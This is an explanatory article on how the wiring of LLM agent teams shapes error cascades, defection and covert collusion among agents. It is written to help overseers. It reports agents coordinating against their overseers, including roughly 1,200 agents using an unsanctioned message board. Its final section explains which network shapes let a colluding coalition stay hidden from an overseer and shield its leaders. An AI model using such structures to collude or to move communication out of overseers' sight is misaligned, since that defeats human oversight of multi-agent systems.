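# How communication graph structure shapes covert coordination among LLM agent teams

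## Agent teams as graphs, and three ways they go wrong

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads text, chooses a next step, calls a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and reads the result. An LLM agent team, or multi-agent system, consists of several such agents working on one job. Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* describes it as several LLM instances with separate contexts, coordinated by ordinary code. A model's context is the text it receives before producing its next output. Because each agent has its own context, it can see only the parts of its teammates' work that reach it in a message or a file.

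A team's communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others. The agents are its nodes and the channels are its edges. Developers mostly choose the graph for speed, cost and quality of work, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), a paper on diagnosing failures in agent teams, notes that research on these graphs has mainly had the same aims. But the graph also affects safety. It affects how far one agent's mistake spreads and whether some agents can engage in covert coordination, which is joint action that the people responsible for the system do not know about or have not sanctioned. It also affects what is visible to the overseer, the person or system that watches the team and stops it if needed.

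### What an edge does

In most teams, an edge from one agent to another means that the first agent's output is copied into the second agent's input. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define edges this way in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, where an agent's prompt in round *t* is its original prompt plus whatever its neighbours wrote in round *t* − 1. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses edges of this kind in its experiments. In the version where all agents can reach each other, every agent first answers a question alone, then receives a block of text listing all the other agents' answers and inviting it to revise its own.

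Often the sender passes on only a summary. In an example from Anthropic, a customer-support agent needs to know about an order. A separate agent reads the order history, which may exceed 2,000 tokens (word fragments), and the code inserts a summary of 50 to 100 tokens into the support agent's prompt. The support agent sees only the summary, so it has no way to notice what was left out.

Each edge carries plain text, which can hold a fact, a guess or an instruction. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, argue that in a well-isolated team a message stays a bounded contribution, and that failure begins when the receiving agents trust it by default. Distance also matters, because an agent's text reaches its neighbours directly but reaches agents further away only if those in between repeat it, and each of them may shorten, garble,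 correct or drop it.

### Six ways to wire a team

In a **star**, one central agent, the hub, has a channel to every other agent, and there are no other channels. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement, which it calls "orchestrator-subagent", as the starting point for most uses. A typical case is automated code review, in which a lead agent sends the security, test-coverage and style checks to separate agents and merges their reports. The known weakness is the hub. If the security agent finds a flaw that matters to another agent's work, the hub has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and details tend to get lost after several such handoffs.

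A **hierarchy** is a tree-shaped graph in which a top agent directs managers, who direct workers. It suits jobs too large for one hub. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor working at once on a single project and writing over a million lines of code. According to Willison's (2026) weblog note of the same title, Cursor settled on an arrangement in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

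In a **chain**, messages pass along a line of agents. *ST-EVO* (2026) lists MetaGPT and ChatDev as chains, because their agents play the roles of a software company and hand their work from one role to the next. Joining the two ends of a chain gives a **ring**, in which every agent has exactly two neighbours. Rings seem to appear mostly in experiments. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compares six graphs, including a ring, which is a useful control because every agent in it has the same position.

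A **complete graph** lets every agent message every other agent. It is the natural choice when several agents answer the same question and then compare answers, as in the revision experiment above.

The last arrangement, the **shared message board**, is a common store that all agents on it can read and write. Anthropic suggests it for research in which one agent searches academic papers, another industry reports and a third patents, and a name found in one search should immediately inform the others. As a graph, the board looks like a star with a passive store at the center. Nine agents need only nine connections to reach one another, and no central agent decides what to pass on. The board also keeps old messages, so agents that join late can read them.

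These names are not standard, so results are harder to compare than they look, and a finding about "chains" means little unless the reader knows which agents read whose messages. In *COOP²* (2026), a study of cooperation in agent teams, the agents in a "chain" speak in turn but broadcast to everybody. In the "chain" of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, each agent reads the answers of all the agents before it. With nine agents, this gives 36 one-way edges, one for every pair, so the graph is a complete graph with directed edges. Yang and colleagues classify the AutoGen framework as a tree, while *ST-EVO* classifies it as a star.

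### Nine agents

Suppose a company has nine agents auditing its invoices, each with its own batch. It can connect them in any of the ways above. In the hierarchy, one top agent directs two managers, and each manager directs three workers. Every channel carries messages in both directions.

| Graph | Edges | Largest number of neighbours | Longest shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 8 | 8 | 2 |
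| Ring | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Chain | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Hierarchy (1 + 2 + 6) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Complete graph | 36 | 8 | 1 |

The last column gives the largest distance between any two agents in the graph, where distance is the smallest number of edges a message must cross to get from one to the other. In the hierarchy this is 4, because a message between workers under different managers goes up to the first manager, up to the top agent, down to the second manager and down to the second worker.

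The **density** of a graph is the number of its edges divided by the number of possible edges. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so the complete graph has density 1, the ring has density 9/36 = 0.25, and the star, chain and hierarchy all have density 8/36, or about 0.22. Density alone is a poor guide to a graph's structure, since the star, chain and hierarchy have the same density but longest paths of 2, 8 and 4 edges. Cutting any one edge in those three graphs splits the team in two, because connecting nine agents takes at least eight edges. The ring has nine edges and stays connected if one is cut.

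**Centrality** measures how much depends on a single agent's position. The simplest version counts the agent's neighbours. Another, called betweenness, counts how many of the 28 pairs among the other eight agents have their shortest path through that agent. The hub of the star lies on all 28 paths, the middle agent of the chain on 16, any agent in the ring on 6, and any agent in the complete graph on none. In the hierarchy, each manager lies on 18 paths and the top agent on only 16, because each manager's three workers can reach one another and everyone else only through that manager. Two workers under the same manager can therefore exchange messages that don't pass through the top agent.

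There is some evidence that these measures are related to how LLM teams behave. Liu and colleagues planted private details in one agent's memory and had another agent try to extract them over up to ten rounds. More details leaked when the graph was denser, when the attacker was closer to the target, and when the target was more central. Chains and trees leaked least. The teams had only four to six members, and leaking a secret is a different failure from the ones below, so the result is better evidence for the measures than for any ranking of graph shapes for other purposes.

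### Collusion, defection and error cascades

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of failures among AI agents. It lists three failure modes: miscoordination, where agents fail to cooperate despite a common goal; conflict, where they fail to cooperate because their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate when nobody wanted them to. The report also lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One is network effects, where small changes in the agents or in how they are connected can produce large changes in the whole group's behavior. The report discusses the spread of errors under network effects, and defection mostly under conflict, where it covers situations in which selfish incentives diverge from the collective good.

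**Collusion** is coordination by some agents, the coalition, toward a goal that conflicts with the system's intended one. Hammond and colleagues have markets mainly in mind, where firms are supposed to compete. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, carry the idea over to teams that are supposed to cooperate, and make it measurable. Let *F* be the score of the team on its intended objective. A coalition of two or more agents is "Δ-collusive" if its choices, with a fixed baseline for the other agents' choices, satisfy

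*F*(normal operation) − *F*(with the coalition's choices) ≥ Δ.

If the nine auditors normally catch 90 false invoices but only 70 when two of them approve each other's batches unread, the pair is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 20. The formula alone can't distinguish collusion from two agents making the same honest mistake, since both lower *F*. Nakamura and colleagues also have another language model read the agents' conversations and score them for collusion.

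Agents can collude without communicating. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) separates explicit collusion, in which agents exchange strategic information directly, from implicit collusion, in which they arrive at the same strategy independently. It cites experiments in which LLM agents, acting as rival firms that each chose how much to produce, divided up a market without being told to. Changing the communication graph cannot prevent implicit collusion, because it does not depend on any edge between the agents.

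The graph does matter for explicit collusion. A star hinders collusion among the outer agents, but it also spreads the hub's mistakes. Suppose one outer auditor proposes to another that they approve each other's invoices unread. The proposal has to pass through the hub, and a hub that follows its instructions can refuse to forward it and alert the overseer. But if the hub uses a wrong exchange rate, all eight other auditors receive the wrong figure in one step, and they can check it with one another only through the hub.

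That kind of spread is an **error cascade**, in which one agent's mistake or false claim travels through others who rely on it. In an early example, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about each original article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, which matches the eight handoffs from one end of the nine-agent chain to the other. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and instructions such as adopting a humorous tone make losing facts likely, so the size of the drop should not carry over to current teams, though the direction probably does. Anthropic, writing about much newer models, still reports a "telephone game" among agents that divide software work by role, with information degrading at each handoff.

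A chain does, however, slow the spread of a sudden error. If the auditor at one end misreads the exchange rate, the mistake needs eight handoffs to reach the other end, and anyone along the way may catch it. In the complete graph, all eight teammates can receive the mistake immediately, though each also has seven other colleagues to check it against. But the chain also makes a small pact easier to hide, because any two adjacent auditors have a private channel, one that only some agents can read. The fourth and fifth auditors, for example, can agree to skip their invoices without any third agent carrying the message.

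The table does not show this kind of privacy. A complete graph with 36 edges could represent 36 separate lines, each readable only by the two agents it connects, or one open conversation that every agent reads. The edges and path lengths are the same in both cases, but only the separate lines give each pair a private channel.

**Defection** is an agent's choice to abandon a joint plan for its own gain. Suppose the nine auditors have agreed to spend part of their computing budget rechecking one another's work. An auditor that skips its share saves the budget and still benefits from the others' checks. In the ring only its two neighbours can notice directly, whereas in an open complete graph all eight colleagues can notice and stop helping it, which should discourage defection. This discourages defection from a bad plan equally well. If the nine have instead agreed to approve everything unread,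 the open complete graph lets every member see who has defected and put pressure on it. In the ring the agreement might collapse before most members knew that anyone had defected.

Defection from a collusive plan can help the overseer. An auditor that defects checks its invoices properly and may report the others. Whether a graph that reduces defection is desirable therefore depends on what the agents have agreed to do, which the overseer often does not know.

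### The intended graph and the actual graph

So far we have assumed that agents use the channels their designers gave them. The **intended graph** consists of the channels the designers meant to exist, and the **actual graph** consists of the channels the agents use. The actual graph may be smaller if some agents never write to each other. It may also be larger, because any place where one agent can write and another can read, such as a folder, a code comment or a calendar entry, can serve as an edge.

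A single product can contain different graphs. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, "subagents" report only to the conversation that started them, which makes a star. "Teammates" message each other directly and can share a task list, which is closer to a complete graph with a message board attached. The tool does not give teammates separate copies of files, so users have to divide the files among them. Suppose the invoice company chose the star but let all nine auditors edit one spreadsheet. One outer auditor could then leave a note for another in a spare column without going through the hub. The star would no longer protect against their pact, although the design document would still show eight edges and a hub.

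Hammond and colleagues call such changes "network rewiring" and warn that a gradual change in connections can tip a whole network into different behaviour. The actual graph can differ radically from the intended one. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although they were meant to be isolated from one another and their intended graph therefore had no edges. An overseer has to reconstruct the actual graph from records of who wrote what and who read it, and a log of the official channels will not contain the unofficial ones.

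## What models of contagion and fault tolerance predict for each shape

Two bodies of theory that predate LLMs make predictions about these graphs. Epidemic models predict that an infection is less likely to keep spreading through a graph with few edges. The theory of fault tolerance, a branch of computer science, predicts that honest machines are better able to agree when some machines lie if the graph has many edges.

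### The epidemic threshold

Suppose one of the nine auditors misreads an exchange rate. In the simplest epidemic model for networks, each auditor either has the error or does not. An auditor with the error passes it to each neighbour at rate *β*, corrects it at rate *μ*, and can pick it up again after correcting it. The key quantity is the ratio *λ* = *β*/*μ*, the average number of times an auditor would send the error along one edge before correcting it.

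Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that auditor *i* holds the error, and measure time in units of the average time to a correction. The standard "mean-field" equation, which *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, derives from the exact random process, is then

rate of change of *p*ᵢ = −*p*ᵢ + *λ*(1 − *p*ᵢ) × (sum of *p*ⱼ over the neighbours of *i*).

The first term is correction. The second is infection, which requires that auditor *i* does not yet hold the error and that some neighbour does. While the error is still rare, 1 − *p*ᵢ is close to 1, and the equation simplifies to

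rate of change of *p*ᵢ ≈ −*p*ᵢ + *λ* × (sum of *p*ⱼ over the neighbours of *i*).

Every connected graph has one pattern of positive values, one per agent, in which each agent's neighbours have values that add up to the same multiple of its own. This multiple, Λ, is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each connected pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. In the star, Λ is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. The hub has a value of 2.83 and each of the eight outer auditors has a value of 1. The outer auditors' values add up to 8, which is 2.83 times the hub's value, and each outer auditor's only neighbour is the hub, whose value is 2.83 times its own.

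If the probabilities follow this pattern, they all change at *λ*Λ − 1 times their current size. No other pattern grows faster, so a rare error dies out when *λ*Λ is below 1, which means when

*λ* < 1/Λ.

| Graph (nine agents) | Λ | Threshold 1/Λ | *λ*Λ when *λ* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.90 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchy | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Star | 2.83 | 0.35 | 1.13 |
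| Complete graph | 8 | 0.125 | 3.20 |

At *λ* = 0.4, the wrong exchange rate dies out in the chain, the ring and the hierarchy, but spreads in the star and the complete graph. The star has no more edges than the chain, but its threshold is lower because the hub can pick up the error from any outer auditor and pass it back to all of them.

The gaps between shapes widen as teams grow. A ring has Λ = 2 at any size, while a complete graph of *n* agents has Λ = *n* − 1. For a star, *Virus Dynamics on Starlike Graphs* (2011) derives a threshold inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outer agents, so a star with 100 outer agents has a threshold of 0.1. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) proves, for a very general family of epidemic models, that the shape of an undirected graph affects the threshold only through Λ.

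### What the threshold leaves out in a small team

The mean-field equation treats the states of neighbouring agents as independent, but they are correlated. An auditor that holds the error probably got it from a neighbour or has already given it to one, and passing it to that neighbour again has no effect. Simon and Kiss (2017), in *On bounding exact models of epidemic spread on networks*, proved that the equation therefore gives an upper bound on infection. A team below the mean-field threshold will not have a lasting outbreak, but a team above it may also avoid one.

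Chance matters a great deal with nine agents. *Fundamentals of spreading processes in single and multilayer complex networks* (2018) notes that an infection eventually disappears in any finite population. Crossing the threshold therefore only makes it last longer. For the complete graph, the average duration has an exact formula. At *λ* = 0.25, twice the threshold, an error that all nine auditors hold lasts about 15 average correction times, compared with about 3 if they corrected it without reinfecting one another. Among thousands of agents, the same ratio would make the infection nearly permanent.

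The threshold is also a single number for the whole graph, so it doesn't reflect where the error starts. In the star at *λ* = 0.4, an outer auditor has a 71% chance (1/1.4) of correcting its mistake before passing it to anyone. The hub, which has eight neighbours, has a 24% chance (1/4.2).

A more basic problem is that the threshold concerns whether an error keeps circulating, which may not be what the company cares about. If messages in a chain travel only one way, an error can never return to an agent that has corrected it. Λ is then zero and every error "dies out", although the last agent may already have put it in the final report. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, found this problem when they tested a related eigenvalue measure on teams of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The agents updated a record over twelve steps, in 100 trials per graph. The one-way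 chain was far more stable than a star or a mesh by this measure, but it accumulated the most error, about 2,090 units against 1,180 for the star and 1,240 for the mesh. Parks and Alharthi explain that every agent adds a small mistake of its own. In the chain, these mistakes pass from one agent to the next, while the star and mesh combine the work of four agents at each step, which should roughly halve the error. The star and mesh also used at least four times as many agents per step, so some of their advantage comes from extra work.

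Other researchers have applied the threshold to LLM teams more directly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a version of the model to teams of several shapes and reproduces fast saturation in dense and hub-centred graphs. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same mathematics to estimate how many more unsupported claims each unsupported claim produces. Eigenvalues are not always comparable across such papers. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how preferences spread between agents, counts each agent's influence on itself as 1. As the paper acknowledges, any influence between agents then pushes the eigenvalue above 1, so a value slightly above 1 in its model does not indicate a cascade.

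### Contagion that needs several sources

So far one neighbour has been enough to pass the error on. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, a person adopts something only after contact with two or more different sources. Hearing the same story five times from one colleague counts as only one source. Centola and Macy were thinking of cases such as strikes, risky migrations and unproven technologies, where people want to see others join before they take the risk themselves, and strange stories, which people want a second person to confirm.

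A wrong exchange rate looks like ordinary data, so an auditor will probably accept it from one colleague. A proposal to approve invoices unread conflicts with the auditors' instructions, so an auditor might agree only after several colleagues have. Suppose each auditor joins such a pact when two of its neighbours have joined, and two adjacent auditors start it. In the chain and the ring, the pact spreads no further, because the next auditor has only one neighbour in it. The outer auditors of the star and the workers of the hierarchy have only one neighbour each, so they cannot be recruited. In the complete graph, all seven remaining auditors join at once.

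The result is very different on a slightly thicker ring, where auditors numbered 1 to 9 are each linked to the two nearest on either side, for a total of 18 edges. Auditors 1 and 2 start the pact. Auditor 3 joins because both are its neighbours, then auditor 4 joins because of 2 and 3. The pact spreads the same way in the other direction, and all nine have joined after three rounds. It can spread because the graph is clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, so a new recruit and its recruiter have contacts in common.

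If two of the 18 edges are replaced with longer ones (1–3 with 1–6, and 2–9 with 2–5), the wrong exchange rate can reach six auditors from the two starters in one step instead of four. But the pact stops completely, because auditors 3, 4 and 5 have only auditor 2 as a source, auditors 6, 8 and 9 have only auditor 1, and auditor 7 has neither.

Centola and Macy explain this by the width of the bridge between two neighbourhoods, which is the number of edges in it. A simple contagion can cross a bridge of one edge. On a ring lattice such as this one, a contagion that needs *a* sources can cross only a bridge of at least *a*(*a* + 1)/2 edges, which is three edges for two sources. They also simulated 40,000 people with eight neighbours each and rewired the edges at random. Some rewiring could speed up a complex contagion with a low threshold, because the neighbourhoods had more edges than the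 contagion needed. Beyond a critical amount of rewiring, contagions went from succeeding in nearly every run to failing in nearly every run.

This result depends on a strict threshold. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long edges speed up complex contagion too if people have even a small probability of adopting after contact with a single source. In the rewired graph above, if one of the six auditors with a single source adopts early in this way, all the others follow. LLM agents usually choose their words with some randomness, so a perfectly strict threshold is unlikely, and long edges are probably not a dependable defence against a pact.

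The outcome also depends on whether agents count their neighbours in the pact or compare them with the neighbours outside it, a distinction Centola and Macy also draw. Suppose an auditor joins only when at least half of its neighbours have. Two starters then recruit no one in the complete graph, where every other auditor sees two members and six non-members. In the ring they eventually recruit everyone, because the next auditor along always has one of its two neighbours in the pact. This reverses the ranking of the two graphs from the case where two sources were enough.

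### Outvoting a liar

Agents also use edges to check what they hear, a benefit the epidemic model leaves out. In that model, adding an edge to a connected graph always lowers the epidemic threshold, and the safest team is one whose agents never exchange messages.

Computer scientists have studied checking of this kind since around 1980, under the name of the Byzantine generals problem. A Byzantine member of a network may do anything, including telling different things to different neighbours. The honest members must all settle on the same version of each message, and if the sender is honest, it must be the version that was sent. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved that a protocol can guarantee this despite *f* Byzantine members if and only if the network has

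- at least 3*f* + 1 members, and
- at least 2*f* + 1 independent paths between every two members, meaning paths that share no one in between.

The condition on paths lets the receiver recover an honest sender's message by majority vote. The sender sends a copy along each of 2*f* + 1 independent paths. The *f* liars can corrupt at most *f* copies, so at least *f* + 1 arrive intact and outnumber the false ones.

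The condition on numbers is easiest to see with three members who can all talk to each other, one of whom may be lying. Zoe tells Xavier that the exchange rate is 1.08, and Yann tells Xavier that Zoe said 1.80. Xavier can't tell whether Yann is lying or Zoe told them different rates. Xavier and Yann each have to accept the rate they heard directly from Zoe, in case Zoe is honest. If Zoe was the liar, the two honest members now hold different rates.

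To tolerate one liar, a team needs at least four members and three independent paths. A team of nine auditors is large enough, but of the five original shapes, only the complete graph has enough paths.

- In the ring there are two paths, so an auditor may hear one rate from the left and another from the right, with nothing to break the tie.
- In the star there is one path, and a lying hub can tell each outer auditor something different.
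- In the hierarchy there is also one path, and a lying manager controls everything its three workers hear from the rest of the team. The chain fails in the same way.
- In the complete graph there are eight paths, enough for one liar or two. Three liars would be a third of the team, which is too many.

The ring with four neighbours each has four independent paths, so it can withstand one liar with half the edges of the complete graph.

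The theorem covers the worst case, in which the liars may work together, so *f* can also stand for the size of a collusive coalition. It guarantees agreement but not accuracy. If an honest auditor misreads the exchange rate and reports it, the protocol will deliver the wrong figure to everybody. The theorem's conditions are stricter than many agent teams need, because they assume that a member can misreport what others said. If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, agreement in a complete graph is possible with any number of liars. The code that runs an LLM team can provide much of this protection by delivering every message unaltered, under its sender's name, to all agents at once. A liar then cannot tell two colleagues different things, as it could over 36 separate private lines.

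Where the conditions apply, they conflict with keeping the epidemic threshold high. An agent with 2*f* + 1 independent paths to others must have at least 2*f* + 1 neighbours, and Λ is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. A graph that withstands *f* liars therefore has an epidemic threshold, 1/Λ, of at most 1/(2*f* + 1), which is a third for one liar and a fifth for two. The chain, ring, hierarchy and star all have thresholds above a third, and all fail with one liar. The four-neighbour ring is a compromise, with a threshold of 0.25, double that of the complete graph. But it is also the graph in which a pact that needed two sources spread to the whole team.

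### When a graph can be both reliable and safe from cascades

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses a similar conflict for honest agents who make mistakes. In its contagion model, an agent that receives a false claim may reject it before repeating it, or repeat it for a while and then correct it. Let *τ* be the total exposure that an agent repeating the claim gives each neighbour, and *q* the chance that an exposed agent repeats it. The claim spreads if *qτ*Λ is above 1, so *qτ* has the same role as *λ* above.

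Each agent improves its reliability by taking a majority vote over its own private signal and one such signal from each neighbour, where each signal is correct with probability *p*. An accuracy target therefore sets a minimum number of neighbours per agent, *k*. Λ is at least the smallest number of neighbours any agent has, so *qτ*Λ is at least *qτk* in every graph that meets the target. If *qτk* is 1 or more, no graph is both accurate enough and safe from cascades. If it is below 1, the best choice is a connected graph in which every agent has exactly *k* neighbours, if one exists.

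For the nine auditors, suppose each signal is right 80% of the time and the company wants 90%. A majority of three signals is right 89.6% of the time, so the ring just misses the target. A third neighbour adds nothing, because four signals can tie. Five signals give 94.2%, so *k* is 4 and the four-neighbour ring is the best graph, provided *qτ* is below 0.25. The complete graph is more accurate, at 98%, but is safe only if *qτ* is below 0.125. In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents with signals right 65% of the time need 16 neighbours each to reach 90%. With *τ* = 0.12, regular graphs with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent are safe if a third of exposed agents repeat the claim, but no graph that reaches 90% accuracy is safe if two thirds repeat it.

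The vote calculation assumes that signals are independent. Agents built on the same model tend to share mistakes, so real teams would need more neighbours than it gives, and might never reach the target. The other important assumption is that every added edge adds exposure. Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold does not depend on density if each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours. Fixed exposure per edge seems closer to how most LLM teams work, since the code can copy the same full message to two recipients or to twenty.

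Niu and colleagues also simulated 21,000 runs with 32 agents, counting an outbreak whenever at least seven agents repeated the claim. When a third of exposed agents repeated it, outbreaks rose from 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours per agent to 19.6% with 30. The 30-neighbour graph is above the threshold, yet about 80% of its runs had no outbreak, so for a team of this size the threshold is better understood as a range over which risk rises than as a sharp boundary.

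They then tested six agents running the model grok-4.3, with one false claim planted in each of 36 tasks. On average, 0.67 of the first agent's neighbours accepted the claim in a ring, 1.33 in a graph with four neighbours each, and 1.67 in the complete graph. In every graph this was exactly a third of the neighbours exposed. The experiment's design largely determined that fraction, because each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and a score of 0.80 for its colleague's, and two of the six had their own scores set below 0.80. The model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. The test confirms that more edges mean more exposures when agents obey such a rule, but it doesn't measure how readily an LLM agent believes a false claim in ordinary work.

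### Filtering out bad answers

Dolev's conditions describe what a carefully designed protocol could achieve. LLM agents that talk to each other without one do worse. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026) asked agents in a complete graph to settle on a number when none of them had a preference, and found agreement unreliable even without liars. In most failures, the agents stalled rather than agreeing on a corrupted value.

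Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, repeated the game with 15 honest agents running a very small Llama model. In theory, these 15 can still agree when up to seven liars are added. With only two liars, they agreed in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the batch of ten. Agreement rose to 100% when Anand and Pappas added a filter from classical fault tolerance, which removes the few highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees them. The liars in this test pushed toward extreme values, so a liar that proposed moderate values could still get past the filter.

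Answers in prose have no highest or lowest value, so a filter needs another way to rank them. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) ranks them by each agent's reported confidence in its own answer, and reports that seven-agent teams kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members. That is far above the classical limit of one third, but the result relies on malicious members reporting their confidence honestly.

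Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, removed that assumption by having the liars always report full confidence. In their own protocol, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself. It discards the answers it scores below its own, starting with the lowest, up to a limit of *F*, the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any agent may have. It then revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this process for six rounds.

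The protocol requires the graph to be (*F* + 1)-robust, which means that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Otherwise, the filter could cut both groups off from the rest of the team. In the nine-agent ring with *F* = 1, for example, auditors 1 and 2 might each discard the neighbour on their outer side and hear only each other, while auditors 5 and 6 do the same. The chain, star and hierarchy also fail for *F* = 1. The complete graph of nine passes up to *F* = 4, which is more than Dolev's limit of two liars. Lee and colleagues can allow more because each of their agents can also try to solve the questions alone, and because their guarantee is weaker. They guarantee only that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as well, in that agent's own judgement, as the worst answer from a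 reliable agent.

In the hardest test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics with three liars. Before discussion, all four honest agents solved every problem. After discussion weighted by self-reported confidence, the honest majority was right on 10% of problems. With the new protocol, it was right on 93.3%, both in the complete graph and in a sparser graph designed for robustness, so discussion still made these agents less accurate. Discussion helped more when the team included weaker members. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a team of four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one liar raised its average accuracy from about 56% to 62% or 63% in each of three graphs.

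The results hardly differed between graphs, but every graph tested met the robustness condition. Lee and colleagues did not run the protocol on a ring, a star or a hierarchy, so they have shown that it works on robust graphs but not how badly it fails on others. Their lying agents also only sent wrong answers with false confidence. A coalition that argued together for one plausible wrong answer would be a harder test of the filter.

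## What game theory predicts about secret agreements on a network

The models so far assume that some agents pass on errors or lie. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can predict when members of a group gain by joining a secret agreement and when they gain by breaking it. The theory assumes that players pursue payoffs, which LLM agents may not do. Several agents on a team may also be copies of one model with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Both possibilities limit how far the theory applies to LLM teams.

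### Secrecy against efficiency

Suppose all nine auditors have agreed to approve invoices without reading them, and can choose which of them talk to each other. More channels make coordination quicker but give the overseer more to find. Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, worked out which graph best balances speed and secrecy. An overseer can use this to predict the graph that a careful coalition would build.

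Lindelauf and colleagues score every connected graph on efficiency and on secrecy. Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2021), in *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders*, describe the efficiency measure as the normalised reciprocal of the graph's total distance:

efficiency = number of pairs / sum of the shortest distances between all pairs.

The complete graph scores 1, because every pair is one edge apart. In the star, 8 pairs are one edge apart and 28 are two edges apart, so the score is 36/64, or 0.56.

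Secrecy is the share of members that stay hidden, on average, after the overseer finds one of them. *R/secrecy.R*, a program that computes the 2009 measures, includes a version in which the overseer is equally likely to find any member. The overseer then detects each of that member's channels with probability *p*, which exposes the neighbour at the other end. With *n* members and *m* edges,

secrecy = 1 − 1/*n* − 2*pm*/*n*².

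Here 1/*n* stands for the member found first and 2*pm*/*n*² for its exposed neighbours. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, treats the choice of graph as a bargain between efficiency and secrecy. The standard solution is the graph with the highest product of the two.

The table gives this product for the nine auditors. In the last column, the overseer's chance of finding a member is proportional to the member's number of neighbours plus one, and the overseer detects all the channels of any member it finds.

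| Graph (nine agents) | Efficiency | Product, *p* = 0.2 | Product, *p* = 0.8 | Product, busy members found more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Star | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Hierarchy | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ring | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Chain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Ring plus edges 1–5, 2–7 and 4–8 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

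Lindelauf and colleagues proved that when every member is equally likely to be found, the best connected graph is either the complete graph or the star. According to the formulas, the complete graph is better when *p* is below 0.5, for a group of any size, because the speed of all-to-all contact is worth the risk. Above 0.5, the coalition does better with as few channels as possible, and the star is the most efficient graph with so few.

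The star is no longer the best graph when the overseer tends to find the busiest members first, because finding the hub exposes everyone. The best graph is then a reinforced ring, like the one in the last row, or a wheel, which is a ring with a hub joined to every member. If efficiency depends on the slowest pair of members instead of the average, graphs shaped like windmill sails are nearly the best. The 2008 version describes the best structures in this case as "cellular-like".

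An overseer who rarely reads the agents' messages should therefore expect a coalition in which everyone talks to everyone. Reading most of the messages should push a coalition toward a single go-between, and investigating the busiest agents first should push it toward small cells or a ring. According to the program's documentation, it is fair to assume that all members are equally exposed early in an operation, but central members become easier to find later.

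*A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2020) finds similar shapes using a different model. A hider designs a network and chooses a position in it, and a seeker inspects and disrupts the network. The best networks for the hider are either equivalent to rings or have a core and a periphery, with each peripheral member linked to just one core member.

Waniek and colleagues studied how leaders can hide from an investigator who ranks members by centrality. They constructed a network in which an inner circle of "captains" passes on the leaders' influence, and proved that every captain ranks above every leader on three standard centrality measures. In the nine-agent hierarchy, each manager already has more neighbours than the top agent and lies on more shortest paths, though the top agent is slightly closer to the others on average. An overseer who inspects only the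 most central agent could therefore stop a manager and miss the agent giving the orders. Waniek and colleagues also proved that choosing which edges to add to an existing network to hide its leaders is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty doesn't protect the overseer of a nine-agent team, because a computer can try many of the possibilities.

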